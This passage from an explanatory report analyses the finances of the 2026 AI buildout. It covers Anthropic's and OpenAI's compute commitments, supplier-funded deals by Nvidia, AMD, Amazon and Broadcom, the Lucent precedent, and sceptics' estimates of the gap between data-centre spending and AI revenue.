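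Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, contracts covered only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic now offers discounts to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years, which passes some of the risk to them.

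Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the draft prospectus, that two customers provided about a fifth of first-half revenue. Parekh adds that Microsoft and Meta have already reduced their spending on Claude.

Suppliers can fail to deliver as well. Parekh counts at least 47 large US data centre projects in 2026 that developers delayed or withdrew, or that opponents blocked. A delay hurts a lab that ordered too little compute, but it usually postpones the bill too, which helps a lab that ordered too much.

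### Anthropic's total commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion in late September 2026 to $900.9 billion in mid-November. New contracts account for some of the increase, but the totals also cover different things.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists the six partners. At that point, Anthropic had agreed to pay at least $252.5 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and $161.2 billion to lease chips through Broadcom. It owed those amounts, 80% of the total, regardless of use. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI's data centres, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for capacity from the chip maker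 AMD.

| Total | Account | What it includes | Non-cancellable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Almazora | Six partners' cloud contracts and chip leases | About 80% |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Not given |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven cloud contracts and chip leases | 70% |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Most of the cloud contracts |
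| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | No breakdown | Not given |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that haven't started | Probably at least half |

From the $518 billion total to the $630 billion total, the maximum for xAI's data centres rose to $120.5 billion and Microsoft's minimum rose by $13.5 billion. The larger total probably also includes contracts worth up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These changes make up roughly the whole difference between the two totals.

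The $125–150 billion in Forlini's total appears to be an expansion of the Google deal, which Sean notes is missing from the filing's table of obligations. Adding that amount to Tully's $630 billion gives $755–780 billion, which may be how Mowshowitz reached "roughly $800b".

The $900.9 billion total is much larger mainly because it includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't started by September 30. Anthropic can end some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion, of which $441.7 billion is non-cancellable. The non-cancellable amount is 66% of AIStockWire's count and 49% of the $900.9 billion, though some of the leases AIStockWire leaves out may also be non-cancellable.

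The timing of the payments matters more to Anthropic's survival than the total. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

So far, Anthropic is much less exposed than the lab in Amodei's example. Suppose its revenue never rises above $68 billion a year, its other costs stay at about $31 billion a year, and it buys only the compute it has committed to. It would be about $33 billion short in the first year and about $80 billion a year short after that, when its compute commitments average $117 billion a year. The $131.9 billion it held in September and the $81.3 billion from its IPO would last until about the end of 2029. If revenue immediately fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the money would last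 until early 2029. It would last longer if Anthropic cancelled its more flexible contracts.

### OpenAI's total commitments

OpenAI's $750 billion is a projection of its spending through 2030, and its known contracts don't fully account for it. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of contracts, some of which run past 2030:

- about $300 billion with Oracle
- $250 billion with Microsoft
- $138 billion with Amazon
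- $42.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras

OpenAI can cancel part of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts. No public document gives the cancellation terms for the other $688 billion, or 94% of the total, so outsiders can't calculate a non-cancellable share to compare with Anthropic's.

The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's disclosed deals will cost $614 billion through 2030 if every project stays on schedule, and that annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a Chinese news report). The remaining $136 billion of the $750 billion projection must come from deals that OpenAI hasn't disclosed or hasn't yet made. That part may be the easiest for OpenAI to drop.

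OpenAI's plans have changed several times. In February it presented the $600 billion target as a reduction from earlier ambitions, then raised the target within five months. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The original Nvidia plan was only a letter of intent, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI could renegotiate a signed compute contract as easily.

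### Moving chips between training and inference

The same chips can train a model or run one, because both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A lab with fewer customers than it expected can therefore use the spare chips for research. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a lab can run inference for customers on smaller groups of chips in many places. Spare inference chips are therefore more useful for small experiments, or for the many practice attempts in reinforcement learning, than for one huge run.

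In Amodei's example, a lab rents $100 billion of compute a year and plans to use half of it to serve customers, who pay $3 for each dollar of inference compute. The table, in billions of dollars, extends the example to other levels of demand.

| Demand compared with forecast | Inference | Research | Revenue | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 60 | 40 | 180 | +80 |
| As forecast | 50 | 50 | 150 | +50 |
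| 20% lower | 40 | 60 | 120 | +20 |
| One third lower | 33 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Half | 25 | 75 | 75 | −25 |

The lab uses all its chips in every row, but the supplier still wants $100 billion. The lowest demand at which revenue covers the compute bill, as a fraction of the forecast, is:

**(1 − gross margin) ÷ share of compute planned for inference**

In this example, the lab can pay for its compute if demand reaches two thirds of its forecast (one third divided by one half). At a gross margin of 30%, roughly what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading product, a lab would need 1.4 times the demand it forecast.

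The extra research has some value, but less per dollar than the research the lab had already planned. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, 50% more R&D compute with the same number of researchers makes progress only about 20% faster. Amodei likewise thinks returns diminish once a lab is spending $50 billion a year on research.

Suppose each spare dollar of compute eventually brings in 40 cents through better models, about what GPT-5 earned per dollar of R&D before OpenAI replaced it. The loss on a spare dollar then falls from $1 to 60 cents, and the purchase set by the newsvendor rule rises from the 52nd percentile of forecast demand to the 64th. But the 40 cents arrives after the compute bill is due, so the lab needs savings or new investors to pay it.

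Whether a lab can find investors to fund more research depends on why demand fell. If customers left for a rival's better model, more research may be what the lab needs, and investors may pay for it. If customers everywhere are spending less on AI, a better model will bring in less money, and investors will probably be cautious too.

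## Suppliers that finance their own customers

A lab that can't raise enough from ordinary investors can turn to the companies that sell it chips and cloud capacity. In vendor financing, a supplier lends to a customer or buys its shares, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's cash comes back to it as revenue.

In a typical deal, a chip maker buys new shares in a lab. The lab signs a contract for the chip maker's products and pays for them partly with the money from the shares. The chip maker books the payments as revenue. Investors may then value both companies more highly, since the chip maker has more sales and the lab has more compute and a well-known backer. If the chip maker already owned part of the lab, it can also record a gain on its older shares.

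The hypothetical lab has $2 billion of gross profit left after paying its other operating costs. If ordinary investors will put in only $5 billion, the lab can spend $7 billion on R&D. If a chip maker also buys $4 billion of the lab's shares, and the lab spends all of that money on the chip maker's products, the R&D budget rises to $11 billion.

The chip maker pays $4 billion and gets $4 billion back. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $1 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect paid $1 billion for shares that would cost anyone else $4 billion, so it can profit from an investment that ordinary investors would refuse. This works only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $4 billion for them, the shares cost the chip maker the full $4 billion.

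### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as they were installed. Big data centres are usually measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Parekh estimates that building one gigawatt costs $50 billion or more, including chips. At that rate the 10 gigawatts would cost at least $500 billion, and Nvidia would have provided at most a fifth of it.

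In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no final agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider funding rounds one at a time (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia then bought $30 billion of shares, which Tech Times describes as the replacement for the original plan.

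Later, in July 2026, Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders to a planned data centre in Ohio wanted to rely on Nvidia's credit instead. Nvidia's shares fell 5% after the first report of the talks. By mid-August, Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion to address investors' concerns about its risk, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026).

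In its quarterly report later that month, Nvidia (2026) disclosed guarantees of up to $105 billion. They cover parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity over 20-year leases. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the builders to finish the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively.

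A guarantee costs Nvidia no cash at the start, but it can make a project much cheaper to finance. If it lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of construction debt by 3 percentage points (an invented figure), annual interest would fall by $3 billion. Dina reports that a separate agreement to finance OpenAI's chips for the site could reach $350 billion. Nvidia would help arrange that money without guaranteeing all of it.

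### AMD's warrants

In October 2025, AMD granted its customer OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants covered up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips.

OpenAI earns the warrants in stages. The first stage depends on installing the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. Later stages also require AMD's share price to reach set levels, rising to $600 for the last.

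The warrants work like a discount that grows with AMD's share price. All 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion at $200 each and $96 billion at $600. OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips, and AMD's other shareholders would then bear part of the cost through dilution. Those shareholders initially seemed unconcerned, as AMD's shares rose about 24% on the day of the announcement.

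### Cloud companies and Anthropic

Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion if certain milestones are met, according to inter.capital. In return, Anthropic signed its ten-year contract with Amazon's cloud. Google invested $10 billion the same month. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The table compares these investments with Anthropic's current minimum spending.

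| Supplier | Investment | Anthropic's minimum spending | Spending per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, so far | $13 billion | $110 billion | $8.50 |
| Amazon, if it invests the full amount | $33 billion | $110 billion | $3.30 |
| Google, April 2026 investment only | $10 billion | $121 billion | $12.10 |
| Microsoft, maximum | $5 billion | $45 billion | $9.00 |

Even if Amazon invests all $33 billion, Anthropic will need another $77 billion from customers or other investors to pay for this compute.

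Amazon also offers Anthropic credit, which becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to capefearadvisors. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or around May 2029. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its stakes in private companies by $12.3 billion, mostly because of Anthropic. This paper gain was larger than the $8 billion Amazon had paid for the notes.

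### Broadcom's chip leases

Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, known as TPUs. Financiers including Apollo and Blackstone funded a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

This arrangement lets the seller receive its money when it delivers the chips, while Anthropic pays for them over several years. Broadcom takes on much of the risk that Anthropic won't pay, and the lenders bear the risk on the remaining $6 billion. Anthropic's planned leases through Broadcom are several times larger than this arrangement, so it could grow a good deal.

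### How much of the money is circular

OpenAI depends on its suppliers much more than Anthropic does. Amazon provided $50 billion of the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced in March 2026, and Nvidia provided $30 billion, so the two suppliers accounted for about two thirds of it. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group whose subsidiary is developing the Ohio site, provided another $30 billion, and other investors provided the remaining tenth or so.

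Anthropic had raised $133 billion by June, and about 17% of that was the $23 billion from Amazon and Google in the investments above. Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged up to $15 billion more in November 2025, and counting all of it would bring the share to about 29%. Anthropic's IPO has since lowered the share.

In 2025, OpenAI paid about half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, which owns part of the company. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, bought $1.17 billion of OpenAI's services, about 9% of its revenue.

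For Nvidia, the share is harder to measure. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. If all of that had come back as orders in the same months, it would have made up 24% of Nvidia's $177.8 billion revenue. Some probably went to companies that buy few of its chips. But a dollar invested by Nvidia can lead to more than a dollar of orders, because it encourages lenders and other investors to put in money.

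Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies that buy its equipment, by promising to rent up to $36 billion of their capacity. The commitment shrinks as other customers take the capacity, so Nvidia in effect insures these firms against a lack of demand. Nvidia's profits also depend on the value of the shares it owns. Gains on those shares came to $23.7 billion in those six months, about 17% of its profit before tax.

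The order books of some cloud companies depend heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of cloud and software contracts. Oracle's contract with OpenAI, worth about $300 billion, was more than half the size of the $523 billion backlog it reported for November 2025. Amazon and Google don't disclose how much of their backlogs comes from Anthropic.

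### Lucent and Nortel

The best-known precedent is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel sold network equipment to new phone and internet companies and lent many of them the money to buy it. By 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, or 24% of a year's revenue. Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion, or 10%.

In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by its customer WinStar, a start-up that sent data by radio between office buildings. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more. As investors stopped funding such companies, Lucent lost both the loans and future sales to the same customers. Its revenue fell by more than half within two years.

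Nvidia's exposure is larger relative to sales than Lucent's was. Its guarantees for OpenAI and smaller cloud companies total $108.5 billion, or 28% of its annualized revenue in the July quarter. Adding the $36 billion of cloud rentals and $25 billion of promised share purchases raises this to 44%.

But Nvidia can afford much larger losses than Lucent could. Paying the full $105 billion of its OpenAI guarantees evenly over 20 years would cost about $5 billion a year, or 2% of its current operating profit. Its operations brought in $74 billion of cash in six months. Those profits come from the same AI boom, though, and would probably fall if OpenAI failed.

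The customers are also different. WinStar never came close to earning what a frontier lab earns, and telecoms companies laid far more fibre than anyone used, whereas Anthropic was short of chips in 2026. OpenAI resembles the telecoms companies more than Anthropic does, because its third-quarter loss exceeded its revenue and it needs new outside money to keep to its spending plans.

Nvidia and Amazon also mostly bought shares, whereas Lucent made loans. A lab doesn't have to repay shareholders, so selling shares is less likely than borrowing to push it into default. If the lab fails anyway, its lenders may recover something, but shareholders usually get nothing.

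Lucent also booked some revenue improperly in 2000, according to US regulators. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is now investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and its focus isn't public, so nothing yet connects it with vendor financing.

### What suppliers know

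Suppliers have a reasonable defence of these deals. They see orders from many customers and can often judge demand better than an outside lender. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their marketplaces, so they can see how much businesses pay for it. If a lab has enough customers but can't build data centres quickly, the problem is temporary and a supplier's money solves it.

In Nvidia's August 2026 earnings announcement, Huang called AI tokens "productive and profitable" (Nvidia, 2026). He added that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that many labs now were. Nvidia is risking its own money on that view, and more than doubled its commitments to its suppliers in a single quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion.

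Anthropic's experience supports the defence. Parekh reports that Anthropic sought more capacity than its large cloud partners were willing to provide. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they push compute on customers to inflate their own sales. Anthropic's revenue also now more than covers its compute, so its own customers ultimately pay for that compute.

OpenAI's sales come mostly from real outside demand, but they don't yet cover its compute costs. Suppliers also have a strong interest in believing that demand will grow. Lucent knew the telecoms market well and still lent to companies that couldn't repay it.

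### If a large lab could not pay

Suppose OpenAI ran out of money. Several of its suppliers would lose an investment and a customer at the same time.

| Company | Financial stake in OpenAI | Expected sales to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion of shares bought in 2026, up to $105 billion of guarantees | Chips, often through cloud companies |
| Amazon | $50 billion investment | $138 billion |
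| Microsoft | Large stake from earlier investments | $250 billion |
| Oracle | None disclosed | About $300 billion |
| AMD | None disclosed | 6 gigawatts of chips |

Most of these sales are years away, so if OpenAI failed, a supplier would lose what it had already spent on OpenAI's behalf and couldn't recover from someone else, rather than the whole contract value. If OpenAI failed in 2027, the Ohio leases wouldn't have begun, and Nvidia would probably owe little or nothing on those guarantees.

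Cloud companies that borrowed to build would be in more immediate danger. Suppose one borrows $40 billion towards a $50 billion data centre and repays it over five years at 8% interest, or about $10 billion a year. The lab's rent leaves the company $12 billion a year after running costs. If the lab fails and the next tenant's rent leaves only $7 billion, the company falls $3 billion short of its loan repayments each year. Its lenders may then have to take over chips whose value is falling.

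Other labs could benefit from cheaper compute. Anthropic, for example, could replace its expensive short-term capacity, though it would still owe the agreed price on its long contracts. It might also find it harder to raise money, because some of the same companies finance both labs.

The greatest harm to chip makers would come from lost orders. If OpenAI's failure cut Nvidia's sales by 10%, its gross profit would fall by about $29 billion a year, several times the average annual cost of its guarantees. Nvidia would also have to cancel or honour its commitments to memory makers and other suppliers, which would spread the losses further.

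Investors saw a small example of this after *The Wall Street Journal* reported, late on December 3, 2026, that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below its target. The next day's share prices, below, except Oracle's, come from *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026), *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) and *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (The Korea Times, 2026). Oracle's comes from a Chinese market report, *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (CFi.CN, 2026).

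| Company | Relation to OpenAI | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents it compute | −12% |
| Nebius and Iren | Competitors of CoreWeave | −11% each |
| Oracle | Rents it compute | about −8% |
| AMD | Sells it chips | −8% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips with it | almost −8% |
| Nvidia | Sells it chips and owns shares | −7.8% |
| SoftBank | Owns shares and develops its Ohio site | −7% |
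| Anthropic | Rival lab | +4% |
| S&P 500 | US share index | −1.5% |

The news about OpenAI was only part of the reason Nvidia's shares fell. Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and the SEC inquiry was already worrying investors. AMD's shares fell just as far, although AMD had no such problem and might even have benefited from Nvidia's trouble. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* (2026) links AMD's fall to concern about future spending on compute. SoftBank's shares were up 15% in Tokyo that day before the report on OpenAI helped turn the gain into a loss.

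Anthropic's rise suggests that investors were worried about OpenAI rather than about demand for AI models in general. But they also sold shares in cloud companies with no comparable OpenAI contract, perhaps because a failed lab's unused chips would lower the rents that all cloud companies could charge. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years. Oracle and Broadcom were due to publish results the following week, which CFi.CN called a test of whether OpenAI's slowdown had reached its suppliers.

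## The sceptics' case that spending outruns revenue

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known sceptical calculation in September 2023 and has updated it every year since. He estimates how much customers must eventually pay for AI products to justify one year's spending on data centres.

*Lessons from David Cahn* quotes the original calculation, in which each dollar spent on Nvidia's chips required about another dollar for energy, and the companies using the chips needed a 50% margin. Each year's Nvidia sales of about $50 billion therefore had to produce $200 billion of revenue over the chips' lives.

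By June 2024 Nvidia's expected sales had tripled. In Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, Cahn reached his new total in three steps:

1. Nvidia's annualized sales were about $150 billion.
2. Chips made up half the cost of owning a data centre, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. Doubling the sales gave a total cost of $300 billion.
3. The companies that rented the computing needed a 50% gross margin, so their revenue had to be double that cost, or $600 billion.

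Cahn then subtracted an assumed $10 billion a year in new AI revenue each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla, for a total of $70 billion. Even with a few more companies included, revenue fell about $500 billion short. OpenAI, which had most of the actual AI revenue, was bringing in $3.4 billion a year.

*AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) lists all of Cahn's totals up to July 2026. The table adds the result for Nvidia's latest quarter. Sales in the earlier rows are Cahn's totals divided by four.

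| Date | Nvidia's annualized sales ($ billion) | With the rest of the data centre | Required lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 430 | 861 | 1,722 |

The last row uses the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres again provide 93% of it, Cahn's method gives $1.9 trillion. However, the following quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and correcting for it lowers the result to $1.8 trillion.

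Cahn checks his total by doubling the large cloud companies' expected data centre spending for 2026, about $750 billion, which also gives $1.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs has a similar baseline of $765 billion for AI capital spending that year, but like Cahn's total, it starts from forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so it isn't independent support.

The roughest step in Cahn's calculation is the doubling to cover the rest of the data centre. He used it to cover energy in 2023 and non-chip capital costs in 2026. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If Nvidia supplied all of that equipment, the multiplier would be 1.25 and the latest total would fall to about $1.1 trillion, before paying for power. Cahn instead expects his method to start giving totals that are too low, because memory prices are rising and it leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs.

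### Lifetime revenue and yearly revenue

Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue that data centres built in one year must bring in over their whole lives. Comparing it with one year of AI sales exaggerates the shortfall, because most of the equipment is new and has years left to earn revenue. The comparison would be fair only if companies had spent the same amount every year for a long time.

Spreading each of Cahn's four totals evenly over the life of the equipment and adding the parts that fall in 2026 gives a rough requirement for that year.

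| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $980 billion |
| 4 years | $785 billion |
| 5 years | $628 billion |
| 6 years | $523 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $118 billion of annualized revenue at the end of September, or 19% of the five-year figure. Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies also sell AI, and Meta uses its chips partly to choose advertisements, so total AI revenue is higher, though nobody publishes a reliable total. These other companies would together need to earn about $500 billion a year from AI to close the gap.

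The gap between spending and revenue has shrunk relative to revenue but grown in dollars. The four largest cloud companies' capital spending plans rose from nearly $400 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion in 2026. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales match its third-quarter sales, the two labs' combined revenue will have risen from $17.7 billion to about $85 billion. On these figures, the cloud companies' spending per dollar of lab revenue fell from $23 to about $8.60, while the difference between spending and revenue grew from about $380 billion to $645 billion.

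*Thoughts on the AI buildout* counts only the data centres that other companies were building for OpenAI and Anthropic, and puts that spending at about $100 billion in 2025, five times the labs' expected revenue.

A lab can have enough revenue even if the industry as a whole falls short. Cahn's rule requires two dollars of revenue for each dollar of data centre cost. Anthropic roughly meets it, with revenue of $2.08 per dollar spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.71 in the third. The rent it paid for that compute already included the cloud companies' profit. OpenAI is on course for about 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in 2026.

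### Bain's $800 billion and HSBC's $207 billion

The consulting firm Bain made a larger estimate in September 2025. *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) projects that AI will need 200 gigawatts of computing worldwide by 2030, and that building it will take about $500 billion a year. Bain assumes, based on what cloud companies can sustain, that each dollar of yearly investment needs four dollars of yearly revenue to support it, so AI would need to bring in $2 trillion a year.

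Bain then estimated how much of the money companies could supply. It assumed that they would move all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvest what AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and R&D, about 20% of those budgets. That still left a shortfall of $800 billion a year, which implies that these sources would supply about $1.2 trillion.

Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) presents the gap as a forecast that AI companies' revenue will fall short. But Bain's $1.2 trillion measures budgets that businesses could redirect, not expected sales. It leaves out new consumer spending and advertising, for example. It is also high, since companies are unlikely to spend all of their savings on AI.

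Spending passed the level Bain had assumed, four years earlier than Bain expected. At Bain's ratio of $4 of revenue to every $1 of investment, investing $750 billion a year would need $3 trillion of annual revenue. But the ratio comes from established businesses, and a fast-growing industry normally invests more relative to its sales.

In November 2025, HSBC calculated that OpenAI alone would need $207 billion of new financing by 2030, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. The bank expected OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs to total $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, and its revenue in 2030 to be just over $213 billion.

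The published parts of this estimate don't add up. Techzine's *OpenAI needs 200 billion to realize its plans* lists $282 billion of free cash flow, $26 billion from Nvidia's investment and sales of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused financing and $17.5 billion of cash. Subtracting these from $792 billion leaves about $443 billion. Lichtenberg describes the cumulative free cash flow as negative. Perhaps HSBC had already deducted part of the compute bill from the cash flow figure, but the press accounts don't include that detail.

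HSBC suggested several ways to close the gap. If 20% of ChatGPT's users paid instead of 10%, revenue would rise by $194 billion. OpenAI could also win more advertising or use its compute more efficiently. The analysts called OpenAI's freedom to adjust its commitments an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*.

Since then, OpenAI has announced or received about $133 billion from investors, or 64% of the gap HSBC projected. Without Nvidia's $30 billion, some of which HSBC had already counted, the share is 50%. OpenAI is also heading for about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, more than the roughly $23 billion that steady growth from 2025 to HSBC's forecast of $213 billion in 2030 would have meant.

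Yet OpenAI's plans have grown too. The company used up $8.5 billion of cash in 2025, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). It expects to use $278 billion by 2030, which is more than the gap HSBC estimated, even though OpenAI forecasts much higher revenue than the bank did.

### Whether customers gain enough

Some sceptics also doubt the benefit of AI to customers. Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, asked in June 2024 what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the early internet offered cheap replacements for expensive services, whereas AI was expensive from the start.

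The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the benefit directly that year. He expected AI to profitably affect 4.6% of work tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. In a US economy of nearly $32 trillion, that is worth about $210 billion a year.

Covello's argument has held up less well than Acemoglu's. Tully reports that 11,900 organizations were each bringing Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Businesses can waste money on a fashionable product for a while, but a twelvefold rise is hard to explain if hardly any of them find it useful.

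Acemoglu's estimate could still be right, because large sales don't show how much productivity has improved. Benjamin Todd, a writer who thinks most people have underestimated AI, agrees that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared. It would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's estimate if national productivity grew well above its earlier trend in the industries using the most AI.

Low prices might also exaggerate demand. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) claims that AI companies inflated demand with massive subsidies that they can no longer afford. Anthropic can't be subsidizing its average customer's computing, because its revenue more than covers its whole compute bill. It may still lose money on heavy users who pay a flat subscription fee. The claim is more plausible for OpenAI, which serves many people for free and spends over two dollars for each dollar it earns.

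### Whether competition removes the profit

Cahn's 2024 article argues that customers can gain a great deal from computing capacity while its suppliers earn little. The owner of the railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high fares because there is room for only so many tracks. Data centres, however, sell nearly identical computing by the hour, and new companies kept entering the business, so Cahn expected prices to fall towards the cost of running the chips.

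The chip shortage has lasted longer than Cahn expected. In June 2024 he thought it was almost over and that Nvidia's next chip, the B100, would bring a "final surge" in demand. Instead, Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, and Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity. But high rents would refute Cahn's argument only if they continued once capacity was plentiful.

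The same test applied to models is whether a lab can keep its margins when rivals are only a few months behind. In the third quarter, Anthropic had at least 42 cents of each revenue dollar left after all compute costs, so Claude isn't yet a commodity. OpenAI's price cuts that year and DeepSeek's success in copying a leading model suggest that labs must constantly defend such margins.

### How long chips last

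Unlike railway tracks, a chip can lose value because a better one comes out, so it can run for six years but stop earning good money after three. Cahn expected the B100 to perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 for 25% more money, which would halve the price of a given amount of computing. Once enough new chips are available, the owner of an H100 may have to halve its rent to compete.

In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years, and Meta spread most of its server costs over five and a half. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last only two or three years, and that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

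Suppose a company pays $60 billion for servers that bring in $18 billion a year after running costs. If it depreciates them over six years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year and reports an annual profit of $8 billion. If it depreciates them over three years, the expense is $20 billion a year and it reports an annual loss of $2 billion. The depreciation period doesn't change its yearly cash flow. The owners' return depends on how long the $18 billion a year continues. It totals $108 billion over six years but only $54 billion over three, which is less than the servers cost.

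Evidence from 2026 favours the longer lives. Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which xAI had opened with H100s in 2024, so those chips still had a customer two years later. But customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones, so the dispute won't end until supply catches up with demand. Burry will have been wrong about H100s if newer chips are easy to get in 2028 or 2029 and H100s still earn more than their running costs.

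Some optimists think the question hardly matters because AI chips earn back their cost so fast. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion and its yearly revenue from inference at $100 billion. At that rate, a gigawatt would satisfy Cahn's rule in one year.

Labs as a whole seem to earn much less than that, partly because research uses many chips but brings in no immediate revenue. If a gigawatt rents for $15 billion a year (an invented figure), Anthropic's third-quarter ratio implies revenue of about $26 billion a year. At that rate, reaching the $100 billion that Cahn requires would take almost four years. The gigawatt would therefore miss Cahn's target if it lasted three years, but far exceed it if it lasted six.

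### Whether reported results flatter the business

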